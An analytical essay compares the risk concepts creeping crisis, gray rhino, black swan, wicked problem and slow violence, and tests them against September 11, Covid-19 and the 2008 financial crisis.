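# Creeping crises compared with gray rhinos, black swans, wicked problems and slow violence

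## Five terms and the questions each one answers

Creeping crisis, gray rhino, black swan, wicked problem and slow violence are terms for large problems that societies notice too late, or notice in time but handle badly. The terms differ in meaning, and they come from different fields and almost fifty years of writing. Writers on risk and policy now often discuss them together, as Monahan (2025) did in *Confronting wicked problems and creeping crises*, an article for emergency planners, so readers can easily mistake them for synonyms.

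Wicked problem is the oldest of the five terms and comes from urban planning. Rittel and Webber (1973), in *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning*, gave the name to policy problems that nobody can define to everyone's satisfaction and that never stay solved. Black swan comes from finance. Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a mathematical trader and essayist, was writing about black swans by 2004. His *Prologue to The Black Swan* (2007) applies the term to an event that lies outside regular expectations, has an extreme impact, and seems explicable only afterwards. Slow violence comes from the environmental humanities. Rob Nixon, a professor of English, coined it for gradual, scattered harm that people usually fail to see as violence and that falls mostly on the poor.

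The term gray rhino comes from policy advice. Michele Wucker, a policy analyst and former financial journalist, introduced it at the World Economic Forum in Davos in 2013, according to LSE's *Meet the leader Michele Wucker*, and published a book on it in 2016. A gray rhino is a highly probable, high-impact threat that people neglect even though it is in plain view. Creeping crisis, the newest term, comes from research on crisis management. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Boin, Ekengren and Rhinard, 2020) defines it as a threat to what a society values or depends on, which builds over time, shows itself in early incidents and never gets an adequate response.

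### An event, a threat, a policy problem, a harm

A black swan is an event that one can date afterwards. A gray rhino and a creeping crisis are threats, so the worst of the trouble may still lie ahead. Wicked problems are questions that face a government, so they have no date. Rittel and Webber's examples include where to put a freeway and how to adjust a tax rate. Slow violence is a harm that people are already suffering.

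More than one of these terms can apply to the same problem, just as a house fire can be an accident, an insurance claim and a bereavement.

In an invented town, a factory has leaked solvent into the groundwater for thirty years. The managers know about the leak from test results and do nothing, so for them it is a gray rhino. When two wells turn foul, the council closes them and gives the matter no more thought. The foul wells are precursor events, small incidents with the same causes as a larger threat still building, and a crisis researcher would see a creeping crisis. The families who drink the water and can't afford to move fall ill over decades, which is slow violence. The case is also a wicked problem, because people who see the leak as the real trouble will disagree with people who see it as the town's poverty about whether the state should shut a plant that employs half the town and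 who should pay for new wells. Black swan fits worst, because the managers knew about the leak.

Some of the terms are harder to tell apart. Boin, Ekengren and Rhinard insist that a creeping crisis differs from a wicked problem, because wicked problems such as poverty and congested roads are chronic, while a creeping crisis is new, uncertain and capable of mobilising a whole society. But they also describe a wicked problem as a widely recognised one that policymakers find hard to solve, which can be true of a well-defined problem too. Their description leaves out the point Rittel and Webber cared about most, that people can't settle what the problem is.

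### Perceived crises and measurable ones

The concept of a creeping crisis deliberately departs from crisis researchers' classic definition of a crisis, which Uriel Rosenthal, Michael Charles and Paul 't Hart set out in 1989. That definition has three parts, as Boin, 't Hart and Kuipers (2017) explain in *The Crisis Approach*. People perceive a serious threat to the basic structures or values of their community, such as its safety, its health or the rule of law. They feel that they must act now. And they must decide under deep uncertainty about what is happening, what will come next and which response would work.

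The ordinary definition of a crisis depends heavily on urgency. Boin, 't Hart and Kuipers name climate change and future pension deficits as threats that produce no widespread sense of crisis because they lack urgency; most politicians don't worry about problems that will arrive after their careers end. Taken strictly, the definition leaves little room for a slow crisis, and "creeping crisis" looks like a contradiction in terms.

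The ordinary definition concerns crises as people perceive them. Researchers who study disasters and infrastructure often use another definition, in which a crisis is a real threat that can do serious damage, whatever people think of it. A flood or a cyberattack, for example, has measurable effects.

In the early 1980s AIDS was killing gay men, drug users and members of minorities in the United States, but for years politicians did not speak of it. Boin, Ekengren and Rhinard write that the Reagan administration began to define the epidemic as a full-blown health crisis only after the film star Rock Hudson died of it in 1985. The crisis was well under way before then if judged by deaths, but had barely begun in the government's perception.

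If a crisis is defined only by perception, there was none before Hudson's death, and a groundless panic counts as one. A definition based only on damage covers the deaths but doesn't explain why officials did not act. Boin, Ekengren and Rhinard therefore use both. They treat the growth of the threat and the attention it gets as two variables, each changing at its own pace, and a society has a creeping crisis while attention lags behind the threat. Either variable can reach a tipping point, where slow build-up turns into rapid change.

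This creates a difficulty, because somebody still has to judge that a threat is real when almost nobody perceives it yet. One of the open research questions the three researchers list is how to identify a creeping crisis before it erupts.

### Why knowledge alone is a poor way to sort them

A popular shortcut is to sort dangers by how much people know about them. The vocabulary comes from Donald Rumsfeld. In February 2002, when he was US defense secretary, a journalist at a Pentagon briefing asked him about reports that no direct link existed between Saddam Hussein and terrorists seeking weapons of mass destruction. Rumsfeld answered with a remark about the limits of knowledge, which he later explained in his memoir, *Known and Unknown*. In the memoir, known knowns are things people know with certainty, such as that gravity makes objects fall. Known unknowns are gaps people know they have,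 and Rumsfeld's example is the exact extent of Iran's nuclear weapons programme. Unknown unknowns are gaps people don't know they have, and his example is the hijackers of September 11.

Rumsfeld did not mention the fourth category, unknown knowns. Lin (2021), in *The Fourth Quadrant*, describes these as things people know in some sense but have forgotten, ignore or wish were not true. One of Lin's examples is two-factor authentication, which the public knows is safer than a password alone but mostly does not use.

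Sources disagree about where gray rhinos belong among the four combinations of known and unknown. The glossary entry in Shared Assessments' *Gray Rhino events (see also Black Swan events)* (2020), written for risk managers, gives "known unknowns" as another name for them. Ostrovska (2026), in *The future of pharmaceuticals*, a foresight paper on medicines and drug policy, classes them as known knowns. Wucker's own book describes the subject as the "unknown known", according to the review in Reading the Markets' *Wucker, The Gray Rhino* (2016). None of the three uses the remaining category, unknown unknowns, which most authors reserve for black swans.

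None of these sources is exactly mistaken, but they disagree about what people know. Shared Assessments took its entry from Lam's *An Animal Kingdom Of Disruptive Risks* (2019), an article for company directors. Lam reasons that people know a trend such as artificial intelligence or climate change could have a massive impact, so the unknown is how to respond. Ostrovska considers the threat itself and finds nothing unknown, because people broadly recognise its likelihood and significance. Wucker means information that people have but refuse to give due weight. Economists use yet another sense. The World Bank report behind Econbrowser's *On Known Unknowns and Unknowns Unknowns* (2019) reserves "known unknowns" for risks with a known probability distribution, a definition that fits a roulette wheel well but hardly applies to a new technology.

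Climate change is also classified differently from one source to another. Lam and Ostrovska both call it a gray rhino, though they place it in different categories. *Redefining uncertainty in our unpredictable world*, from the Institute and Faculty of Actuaries, calls its impacts a "black elephant", an obvious and likely danger that few acknowledge and that may become a gray rhino if left alone for long enough. Ostrovska also uses the term, defining black elephants as highly probable threats that experts recognise but decision-makers don't adequately accept or address. Many readers would take that for a definition of the gray rhino.

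Even the black swan, the easiest of the five terms to place, is used in different ways. Boin, Ekengren and Rhinard describe it as a known risk that people consider statistically unlikely. In a passage quoted in GARP's *Swans, rhinos and elephants are animating risk debates*, Taleb ties black swans to unknown unknowns and calls extreme events that can be modeled in advance grey swans. The first description is much closer to his grey swan.

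Better definitions of "known" would resolve some of these problems, but the method would still fail because three very important things are not facts about knowledge.

Ostrovska's row of known knowns does not separate risks by pace. It includes both population ageing and gaps in pandemic preparedness. The share of the world's people over 65 should rise from about one in ten to one in six by 2050, so a health ministry has decades to train staff for ageing, but it may have only weeks to train them for a new virus. The row lists the same responses for both risks (scenario planning, contingency plans and regular reviews).

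Sorting crises by what people knew also leaves out attention. In a 2016 Carnegie Council talk, *Move Over, Black Swan*, Wucker traces the idea of the gray rhino to two debt crises. In early 2001 Argentina was plainly heading for default, and a proposal was going round Wall Street for creditors to write off about 30 per cent of what the country owed them. Bankers told Wucker, then a financial journalist, that everybody thought this necessary but that they would lose their jobs if they said so in public. Nothing was done, and the creditors lost more than 70 per cent. A decade later Greece was in a similar position, but traders and bankers discussed it openly, and early in 2012 the private creditors agreed to a large restructuring just in time. The people who mattered knew of the problem in both cases, so sorting by knowledge doesn't distinguish them. Two cases prove little, though, and fear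 for the euro gave Greece's creditors a reason to act that Argentina's had lacked. Lin makes a related point about unknown knowns, arguing that science is fairly good at producing knowledge, but that neither it nor any other method of inquiry is much good at stopping people from ignoring what they already know.

Rumsfeld's formula uses the word "we" as if the people who know about a danger were also the people in its path. Nixon's book is largely about cases where they are different people. The United States carried out 67 nuclear tests in the Marshall Islands, the last of them in 1958. Nixon reports that the Atomic Energy Commission had already declared the islands "by far the most contaminated place in the world" in 1956. The contamination was a known known in Washington, while on the islands, well into the 1980s, babies were still being born without heads, eyes or limbs, and lived for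 a few hours.

### Six questions

Six questions are enough to compare the terms fairly, as long as the same ones are asked about each term and they cover more than knowledge.

1. What kind of thing does the term name? The answer decides what evidence counts. To find out whether an attack was a black swan, one looks at what people believed the day before. No such day exists for a wicked problem.

2. Who could foresee it? This asks for particular people. Experts, ministers and residents may have had very different information about the same danger, and "nobody saw it coming" often turns out to mean that nobody in the room did.

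3. How fast does it build? Endings matter here as well as beginnings. Boin, Ekengren and Rhinard borrow a scheme that crosses the speed of a crisis's onset with the speed of its closure, so that a crisis can break out overnight and still cast a shadow for years.

4. Why do people neglect it? They may not know, or may know and have a reason to keep quiet, as the Argentine bankers did. For a single black swan the question is nearly empty, since nobody can neglect what nobody can picture. Taleb's complaint is about the whole class: people plan as though such events did not exist.

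5. Whom does it harm? Nixon builds the answer into the term. Taleb's three attributes mention only the size of the impact, and a black swan need not harm anyone: the spread of the Internet is on his list.

6. What action does the term call for? Taleb wants people to adjust to the existence of black swans and stop trying to predict them. Wucker wants them to face a choice, and to answer for it if they choose badly. Nixon looks for stories and images that could make a slow harm visible, while Boin, Ekengren and Rhinard ask for sustained attention from the authorities. Rittel and Webber warn against expecting any final solution. A wrong label can therefore do damage of its own. Wucker told the Carnegie Council audience that people had used the black swan as a cop-out when bad things happened: nobody saw it coming, so nobody need answer for it.

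## September 11 and Covid-19 as tests of the black swan

Taleb says that September 11 was a black swan and that Covid-19 was not. In both cases, some people had seen danger coming and governments were caught unprepared, so comparing the two is a good test of what Taleb counts as a black swan and whether he applies the term consistently.

### The definition and a problem with it

The term "black swan" comes from the Old World, where people had seen only white swans and assumed that all swans were white until travellers to Australia found black ones. Taleb requires that a black swan be a surprise, that it have an extreme impact and that people concoct an explanation for it afterwards. The first requirement is hard to meet, because nothing in the past must convincingly point to the event's possibility. Examples include the First World War, the sudden end of the Soviet bloc and the stock market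 crash of 1987.

The concocted explanation is an odd part of the definition, because it describes what people do after the event. If Taleb is right, investigators will find clues after every black swan, because stray facts look like clues in hindsight. Clues collected afterwards therefore can't show that an event was foreseeable. Some other evidence must be able to show this, or the label will fit every large surprise. The best candidate is evidence that existed before the event, such as written warnings or proposed precautions. September 11 and Covid-19 differ a good deal in this respect.

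### The turkey and the butcher

Taleb's 2008 essay on the limits of statistics describes a turkey that is fed every day for 1,000 days. Each day adds to its statistical confidence that people care about its welfare, and on day 1,001 it is killed for Thanksgiving. Suppose the turkey uses Laplace's rule of succession, which puts the chance of another success after n successes in n trials at (n + 1)/(n + 2). On the last evening, it would put its chance of being fed the next day at 1,001 in 1,002, higher than ever before. The arithmetic is correct, but the turkey's data contain no information about Thanksgiving.

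In a footnote to a later edition of the prologue, Taleb writes that black swans result from the limits of what people know, individually or collectively, and that the worst mistake readers make is to look for an "objective Black Swan". In his turkey example, the turkey is surprised to be killed but the butcher is not. Likewise, September 11 was a black swan for the victims but not for the perpetrators. Whether an event is a black swan therefore depends on whose knowledge is considered, and at what date. Because the limits of knowledge can be collective, an event can be a black swan for a whole organisation.

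Taleb's glossary describes grey swans as black swans that people can somewhat take into account, such as earthquakes and stock market crashes, though nobody can calculate them precisely. Udland (2014), writing for Business Insider, used this distinction to criticize the bank Société Générale's quarterly chart of "black swan" risks. A danger that a bank has charted can't be a black swan, at least not for that bank. The economist John Kay makes the same point on his website when he writes that the sight of a black swan had been unimaginable to Europeans, which is different from unlikely.

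Even when people know what kind of event to expect, they may be unable to estimate how often it happens, and estimates are worst for the rarest events. According to Taleb's 2008 essay, estimating the frequency of an event that happens once in 1,000 days takes perhaps 3,000 days of records. For an event that happens once in 5,000 days, it takes 15,000 days or more, which is over forty years.

In some fields a single extreme case hardly matters. Adding the heaviest person on the planet to a sample of a thousand people barely changes their total weight, but adding Bill Gates multiplies their total wealth by more than 100,000. Taleb calls the domain where single cases can dominate the total Extremistan. One of the essay's charts follows a portfolio exposed to British interest rates from 1988 to 2008. Close to 99 per cent of its variation came on one day, when the European Monetary System collapsed.

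### September 11 as Taleb explains it

In *Learning to Expect the Unexpected*, a New York Times article, Taleb (2004) called September 11 a "vicious" black swan, one whose unexpectedness helps to bring it about. He argued that if a terrorist attack had been a conceivable risk on 10 September 2001, fighter jets would have been on alert, cockpit doors would have had locks, and the attack would likely not have happened. Three years later, in *The Black Swan*, he dropped the "likely" and wrote that "the attack would not have taken place, period." He added that something else might have happened, but nobody can say what.

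Taleb's argument about September 11 depends on there being an enemy. Hijackers look for a gap in the defences, and if officials close it, the hijackers must look elsewhere or give up. Taleb also uses the Indian Ocean tsunami of December 2004. If people had expected it, the wave would still have come, but it would have done less damage because fewer people would have lived on the coast and there would have been a warning system.

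Taleb imagines a legislator who forces through a law requiring locked, bulletproof cockpit doors, in effect from 10 September 2001. The law prevents the attack, but nobody ever finds out. The airlines resent the cost, the pilots help to vote the legislator out, and he retires thinking he has failed. Officials have little reason to prevent a disaster if nobody can see that they prevented it.

Taleb's argument is weak where it moves from "conceivable" to "prevented". He supposes that the risk was "reasonably conceivable" and, a sentence later, that people "deemed" it "worthy of attention". Only a risk that people think worthy of attention leads to precautions such as locked cockpit doors. People can conceive of many dangers and do nothing about them, as Wucker's Argentine bankers did. So the hijackers' success doesn't prove that nobody could have thought of the plan. Settling that requires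 looking at what people knew beforehand.

### What "unforeseeable" means when people held the pieces

Derbyshire (2026) writes in *Anticipating Surprises by Expanding a Risk Assessment's Possibility Space Into the Unknown* that government agencies had, between them, all the knowledge needed to anticipate the September 11 attacks. Suicide attacks and hijackings had happened before, and the FBI knew that terrorists were training as pilots at American flight schools. Nobody put these facts together, and Derbyshire repeats the common verdict that this was a collective failure of imagination.

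Derbyshire also uses a theory of how designers invent products to show how an analyst might have arrived at the idea of the September 11 attacks beforehand. In this theory, the designer separates established facts from ideas not yet known to be true or false, and moves back and forth between the two. The analyst would start with two facts: some terrorists kill themselves in their attacks, and some hijack aircraft. Combining them gives a new idea, a suicide attack that uses a hijacked aircraft as a missile. The analyst would then look for evidence that makes the idea more or less plausible, and would find that some of the future hijackers were training at flight schools.

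Derbyshire admits that the procedure looks easy because of hindsight. It would also have produced many other combinations, and before the event the true one would have been hard to pick out. Taleb made a similar objection in 2004, before the commission had reported. He argued that to judge whether officials were negligent, one should compare their neglect of this danger with the normal rate of neglect across all the disasters that could have happened, including those that never did. The government may have been using its resources against other risks, with good results that nobody will ever see.

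According to GARP, the insurance broker Aon considers September 11 a grey swan, not a black one, because the threat of a large al-Qaeda attack on the United States was well known. Frankel, in *Black Swans Like COVID-19 are Forecastable*, calls both September 11 and Covid-19 black swans but classes them as "known unknowns", because knowledgeable analysts were fully aware that such things could happen. Rumsfeld, as the previous section explained, put the hijackers among the unknown unknowns.

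These writers mostly agree on the facts but describe the event at different levels of detail. Experts expected "a large attack by al-Qaeda" but, judging by Derbyshire's account, not that "hijackers will fly airliners into the World Trade Center". Any event is predictable if described vaguely enough and unpredictable if described in enough detail, so the useful test is whether people had a description specific enough to act on. A transport official warned only of "a large attack" would not have known whether to secure cockpit doors or guard the ports, but one warned of suicide hijackings would have known to secure the doors.

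People had the information that pointed to the September 11 attack, but nobody had assembled it, so the attack was unforeseen. On that test, it was unforeseeable only if no reasonable effort would have assembled the information. An official who wants to be excused needs this to be true, and neither Derbyshire's reconstruction nor Taleb's reply settles whether it is. September 11 does seem to have been a black swan for the US government as a whole, since Taleb allows for collective ignorance. But this doesn't clear anyone of blame, because ignorance is a poor excuse if the information was close at hand.

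### Why Taleb calls Covid-19 a white swan

In a Bloomberg interview on 31 March 2020, Taleb was irritated that people called the pandemic a black swan, although the prologue of his 2007 book lists epidemics, along with fads and fashion, among the things that follow black swan dynamics. "It was a white swan," he said, and companies and governments had no excuse for being unprepared. Mothership's *Black Swan author Nassim Taleb says Covid-19 pandemic not Black Swan event* (2020) pairs the interview with another passage from the book, in which Taleb sees a risk of "a very strange acute virus spreading throughout the planet" as people travel more.

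Most of the contradiction disappears once one separates pandemics as a class from any particular pandemic. Pandemics belong to Extremistan because a few of them cause most of the deaths, which makes averages of little use. People can know this and still be unable to forecast the next one. Taleb (2020) writes that some events have stable, well-known properties yet don't lend themselves to prediction, and that failing to see this is the central misunderstanding of *The Black Swan*.

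But by the glossary's definition, an event of a familiar kind that nobody can calculate precisely should be a grey swan. *Leadership and decision-making under uncertainty*, a German article, quotes an interview in which Taleb explains that he chose white because a pandemic is certain to happen. For example, if the chance of a severe pandemic were 1 per cent a year, the chance of at least one would be about 63 per cent over a century and over 99 per cent over five centuries.

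This argument would also make September 11 a white swan, because a large terrorist attack on an American city was bound to happen sooner or later too. Taleb describes Covid-19 broadly, as a pandemic, and September 11 narrowly, as an attack with airliners, which is part of why one seems white and the other black. An equally narrow description of Covid-19 would be a new coronavirus spreading from Wuhan in the winter of 2019, which nobody had predicted.

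September 11 and Covid-19 still differ in whether people could act on what they knew. Officials can't tell from a broad warning of terrorism which defence to choose. They can from a broad warning of a pandemic, because masks, trained staff and plans for tracing contacts are useful against almost any virus that spreads through the air.

Governments had that warning in writing:

- In 2015, after the Ebola epidemic, Angela Merkel called for basic reforms to the way the World Health Organization manages pandemics.
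- In 2017 the G20's health ministers spent two days on an exercise about a virus that causes coughing and suffocation and escapes control in a country named "Anycountry".
- In September 2019 the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, an independent expert group, reported that states lacked the capacity to contain a global outbreak, according to Internationale Politik's *Red Herring & Black Swan*.

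Covid-19 was therefore not a black swan for governments, though it may well have been one for a small restaurant owner who had no reason to read such reports.

Covid-19 also contradicts Taleb's claim in the prologue to *The Black Swan* (2007) that "what you know cannot really hurt you." Governments knew about pandemics, and Covid-19 still did them serious harm.

### The warning of January 2020

Taleb also had a more direct reason to be annoyed, because he had co-written an early warning about the virus. On 26 January 2020, the New England Complex Systems Institute published *Systemic risk of pandemic via novel pathogens*, a short note on the outbreak in Wuhan. In it, Norman, Bar-Yam and Taleb (2020) argued that governments should restrict travel at once, before anyone knew how dangerous the virus was. By then the virus had reportedly infected fewer than 2,000 people and killed fewer than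 60, according to a later Guardian article by Taleb and Bar-Yam.

They thought the early figures were probably too low. Estimates of how fast a virus spreads came from past epidemics, when people travelled less. The reproduction number, the average number of people one case infects when nobody is immune, depends heavily on a few "superspreaders" who infect very many, and a small early sample can easily miss them. Deaths also come weeks after infections, so early counts understate the death rate. They did not mention that doctors at first miss mild cases, which makes the death rate look higher than it is, but they were right that the uncertainty was a reason to hurry.

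The rest of the argument is that humanity would very probably survive any one pandemic, but if it takes the same small chance of extinction again and again, its chance of survival falls toward zero. On this view, ordinary cost-benefit analysis doesn't apply to such risks, and societies should accept the short-term economic cost of cutting travel each time a pandemic threatens.

Critics, including the epidemiologist John Ioannidis, complained in 2020 that governments were taking drastic measures without reliable data. Taleb thought this was confused. He had already argued in the 2008 essay that people need evidence that water is safe before they drink it, but don't need evidence that it is poisonous to refuse it.

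That reply works when little is lost by refusing the water. Most outbreaks of new diseases die out, and the note doesn't estimate how often governments would close borders unnecessarily. In January 2020, closing them would clearly have been the right choice. The New Yorker's *The Pandemic Isn't a Black Swan* quotes Taleb telling Bloomberg that governments "did not want to spend pennies in January" and were now going to spend trillions. Still, the note is weak evidence that anyone could have foreseen Covid-19, since China had already put tens of millions of people under travel restrictions when the note appeared, but it does show that there was still time to act.

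### The other labels for the pandemic

Institutional Investor's *Stop Calling the Pandemic a Black Swan* calls Covid-19 a grey swan because experts had discussed the possibility of a pandemic for decades, and SARS, MERS and Ebola had all shown what could happen. The term means nearly the same as Taleb's "white swan", but stresses the rarity of such events rather than their certainty.

Michele Wucker's website presents Covid-19 as a gray rhino because people ignored repeated public warnings. This label describes how the people responsible behaved, which calling an event a black or white swan does not. Warnings did not guarantee preparation, even where plans existed. According to *At the End of Every Pandemic*, a report published a few months before the pandemic ranked the United States as the best-prepared nation, although the country's plans were mostly out of date and concerned influenza.

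Boin and colleagues call Covid-19 a creeping crisis because it arrived in full view and still surprised almost everyone. When China locked down, the rest of the world paid little attention. When the first cases appeared in one European country, the others took no measures. After the first deaths on the US West Coast, the mayor of New York was still telling people to go to restaurants. The virus circled the globe in three months, but the crisis had been creeping for years, as experts predicted a pandemic and governments left themselves exposed.

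The same researchers define a black swan more loosely than Taleb does, in a sense closer to his grey swan. This is a problem because Covid-19 could then be both a black swan and a creeping crisis. Under Taleb's own definition, an event cannot be both for the same observer.

Mormina (2022), in *Knowledge, Expertise and Science Advice During COVID-19*, treats Covid-19 as a wicked problem and asks whether the policy problem in the spring of 2020 was to save lives, keep hospitals from collapsing, prevent an economic meltdown, or all of these. Some scholars go further and call it "super wicked", because the people who had to solve it were also spreading it, no central authority existed, time was short, and governments put off long-term solutions that were costly in the short run. Treating Covid-19 as a health emergency let governments act quickly, but it also narrowed the range of experts they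 listened to, many of whom relied on models of influenza. Officials closed schools and told people to work from home without considering how parents, especially mothers, could work while looking after their children.

This label concerns the response, while the gray rhino concerns the years of warnings beforehand, so both can be right. Only the black swan really conflicts with the others, but it is still in use. *The Evidence-Based Medicine Management of Endometriosis Should Be Updated*, a 2025 medical paper, lists Covid-19 as a black swan alongside the plague. *Warning Signs of Potential Black Swan Outbreaks in Infectious Disease* (Velappan, Davis-Anderson and Deshpande, 2022) uses the term for any rare and devastatingly large outbreak. It covers 32 diseases and reports potential black swans in most of them within the past 20 to 30 years. Its aim of finding early signs that an outbreak will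 become huge is sensible, but if most diseases have had a black swan within a generation, the term no longer means an event that nobody could imagine.

### Objections from people who study risk

Wucker complains that the term "black swan" excuses failure. Glenn McGillivray, who runs a Canadian institute for disaster research, makes the same complaint in *Coronavirus is significant, but is it a true black swan event*, published in The Conversation. Taleb has said much the same on television. Their objection is to misuse of the term, and a stricter definition answers it.

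Derbyshire makes a more fundamental objection, drawing on work with the risk researcher Terje Aven that treats a surprise as a gap in knowledge. They write risk as a pair (C, U), where C is the full range of possible consequences and U is the uncertainty about which will follow. An analyst never has all of C, only a shorter list, C′, of the consequences she has thought of. She also has a measure of uncertainty, the knowledge behind the list and the measure, and some account of the relevant knowledge she lacks. All of these change with time. Surprises come from the difference between C and C′. On 10 September 2001, a suicide hijacking was in C but not in the agencies' C′.

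Analysts can narrow the gap but not close it, because the world keeps changing. If they can narrow it, whether an event is a black swan depends partly on how hard people have looked. Taleb accepts that black swans depend on the observer, so the dispute is about where to direct the effort. He argues that making a system robust to errors is easier than improving predictions, and that very specific lessons can mislead. After the First World War, for example, the French fortified the route by which the Germans had last invaded, and Hitler went around the fortifications.

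Derbyshire replies that robustness doesn't help with everything. Taleb has a method for estimating how far an extreme event could exceed the largest on record. The method doesn't identify a cause and gives little information about timing, so it is of limited use to a regulator who wants to prevent a particular disaster, though it may help one who wants the system to survive any disaster. Derbyshire also points to "dragon kings", a term associated with the physicist Didier Sornette for events so large that they fall outside even the distributions that allow for extremes. They have distinct causes, which may make them easier to anticipate than black swans.

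Covid-19 supports Taleb's advice, because what governments needed beforehand was stocks and staff that would have served in any pandemic, not a better forecast. September 11 is better evidence for Derbyshire, and so is Taleb's own story about the legislator, who saves the towers by imagining the exact attack. Taleb ends his 2004 article by asking society to reward people for "thinking the impossible", which is close to what Derbyshire wants analysts to do as their job.

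### The six questions

1. What kind of thing does the term name? An event, for a particular observer at a particular date. September 11 was one for the victims and probably for the US government as a whole. Covid-19 was not one for any government that had read its own reports.

2. Who could foresee it? The hijackers knew about September 11, and several agencies each knew part of it. Public health experts had foreseen a pandemic for decades, and so had ministers who took part in exercises.

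3. How fast does it build? The definition doesn't say. Boin and colleagues suggest September 11 as today's textbook case of a crisis that breaks out and ends quickly, and list Covid-19 among the slow-burning ones. Taleb also counts the spread of the Internet, which took years.

4. Why do people neglect it? Before September 11 nobody had put together a specific threat that officials could then neglect. Before Covid-19 they had one, and the German article reports that politicians failed to build up protective equipment and staff or even cut them. Taleb's legislator suggests a motive for both, because voters don't thank anyone for a disaster that never happened.

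5. Whom does it harm? Again the definition is silent, apart from the point that one person's black swan can be another's plan. That is a serious gap for Covid-19, where some people could work safely from home and others could not.

6. What action does the term call for? Taleb wants systems that can withstand errors, and rewards for people who think about unlikely dangers. An official who wrongly files a pandemic under black swans may conclude that there was nothing to prepare for, when the masks could have been in the warehouse.

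## The 2008 financial crisis as a gray rhino

Wucker proposed the gray rhino partly to stop officials from excusing themselves by calling a foreseeable danger a black swan. The 2008 financial crisis is a good test of whether she succeeded, because an official inquiry spent more than a year finding out what bankers and regulators had known. In September 2008 the American investment bank Lehman Brothers failed and the insurer AIG nearly did. Credit markets seized up and the economy fell into a deep recession.

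### The rhino and the elephant in the room

In the first chapter of her book, *Meet the Gray Rhino* (Macmillan), Wucker compares the threat to a two-ton animal about to charge. To qualify, enough must already have gone wrong to make a crisis highly probable, and at least some credible experts must have raised the alarm. If a reasonable person could see the threat coming, it is a gray rhino and not a black swan. Her test is what people should have noticed, so someone who honestly saw nothing may still have been facing a gray rhino, whereas Taleb's test depends on what people actually believed.

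In *The Gray Rhino*, Wucker (2016) also counts opportunities as gray rhinos, which stretches the term a good deal. The investor George Soros, for example, saw in 1992 that the pound could not hold its exchange rate, bet $10 billion against it and made $2 billion.

The nearest everyday phrase to "gray rhino" is "the elephant in the room". Wucker explained in a Carnegie Council podcast that the elephant stands still and everyone assumes that nobody will do anything about it. The rhino is moving, so people who do nothing about it are making a choice, and she wants to hold them accountable for it. In an interview with Jaye (2017), *Do "Gray Rhinos" Pose a Greater Threat Than Black Swans?*, she instead said that people talk about gray rhinos and still do nothing, whereas nobody talks about the elephant.

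The second distinction doesn't fit her own first example. The bankers who privately expected Argentina to default wouldn't say so in public, which makes the default an elephant by that test. The first distinction does fit, because Argentina's debts, and with them the creditors' losses, kept growing while the bankers kept quiet.

### Five stages and four kinds

Wucker sorts people's responses to a gray rhino into five stages, modelled loosely on Elisabeth Kübler-Ross's stages of grief. She sets them out in the World Economic Forum's *How can we overcome the most likely risks of 2016?*

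1. Denial. People refuse to see the threat. Denial can help them absorb a shock gradually, but it also delays their response.
2. Muddling. They admit that the problem exists and find reasons to put it off.
3. Diagnosing. They accept that they must act and try to work out the causes and the right solution, often while quarrelling about both.
4. Panic. The crisis has arrived. People are now willing to act but more likely to choose badly.
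5. Action. Sometimes this comes only after the trampling.

A threat is cheapest to deal with while it is still far away, but hardly anyone will support acting then. By the time leaders can get the money and the votes, the cost is enormous.

Wucker also told Jaye about four kinds of gray rhino. A charging rhino needs attention at once. A recurring one, such as seasonal flu or a financial crisis, has come before, so people have some idea of what to do. A meta-rhino is a flaw in how people make decisions, such as choosing a company board whose members all went to the same schools, and it makes every other threat harder to handle. With an unidentified rhino, nobody is yet sure what the problem is. A threat can be more than one kind, since the kinds describe its speed, its history, its causes and how well people understand it. The 2008 crisis was a recurring rhino that was charging by 2007, and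 pay schemes that rewarded bankers for taking big risks were arguably the meta-rhino behind it.

### The build-up and the warnings

At the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *Press Event on the Release of the Final Report* (2011), members of the official US inquiry said that the country's mortgage debt almost doubled between 2001 and 2007, while wages hardly moved. Financial firms turned the mortgages into securities and sold them to investors. From 2000 to 2007 the rating agency Moody's gave its top grade, AAA, to 45,000 of these securities.

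The firms had very little capital to absorb losses. By one measure, the big investment banks had as little as $1 of capital for every $40 of assets in 2007, so a 2.5 per cent fall in the value of those assets would wipe them out. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two government-sponsored mortgage companies, had a combined ratio of 75 to 1, so a 1.3 per cent fall would be enough. The investment banks also borrowed much of their money overnight, so their lenders could refuse to renew the loans any day.

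Several people gave public warnings before the crash:

- In February 2004 Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, told a Senate committee that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac needed limits on their debts and assets, according to HousingWire.
- In the same year the FBI warned that mortgage fraud could become an epidemic with as much impact as the savings and loan crisis, an earlier wave of failures among American mortgage lenders.
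- In 2005 the economist Robert Shiller wrote about a bubble in house prices and a decline in lending standards, as UVA Darden, a business school, recounts.
- In August 2005 the economist Raghuram Rajan told a room full of central bankers that if banks made losses and nobody knew where those losses were, banks might stop lending to one another. The result, in words that MoneyWeek's *Don't believe the excuses* quotes, could be "a full-blown financial crisis".
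- In 2007 business and political leaders surveyed for the World Economic Forum ranked a global collapse in asset prices as the most severe risk they faced.

The idea of a housing bubble was common among the public too. In Naked Capitalism's *Regulators and Industry Insiders KNEW We Were in a Housing Bubble* (2010), a guest writer counted 369 news stories about a bubble in 2004 and 1,608 in 2005. In May 2005, 81 per cent of respondents to an online Wall Street Journal poll thought there was a housing bubble.

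### What people did about the warnings

Denial lasted for years. In January 2008 the World Economic Forum published a report on the danger of mispriced financial risk, based on its survey of business leaders. Wucker writes that when those leaders met at Davos, they disputed their own predictions. In 2013 Greenspan was still claiming that "virtually every economist and policymaker of note" had failed to see the crisis coming.

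The Federal Reserve's record on mortgages is a fair example of muddling. It alone had the power to set lending standards for the whole market, but according to Phil Angelides, the Commission's chairman, it issued non-binding guidance between 1999 and 2006 that covered only 1 per cent of the "abusive" mortgage market. In the opening statement at a U.S. Congress hearing on the regulators, Greenspan was accused of rejecting pleas to intervene. He blamed Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which he said had paid whatever it took to buy subprime securities, which are built on loans to borrowers with poor credit.

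Regulators misdiagnosed the problem when they did examine it. In June 2007 two Bear Stearns hedge funds that had invested heavily in mortgage securities collapsed. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that officials thought the funds "relatively unique", although many others had made the same investments. That summer Ben Bernanke, Greenspan's successor, and Henry Paulson, the Treasury secretary, assured the public that the subprime mortgage trouble would stay contained. A month before Lehman failed, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York was still trying to find out what risks the firm's more than 900,000 derivative contracts had created.

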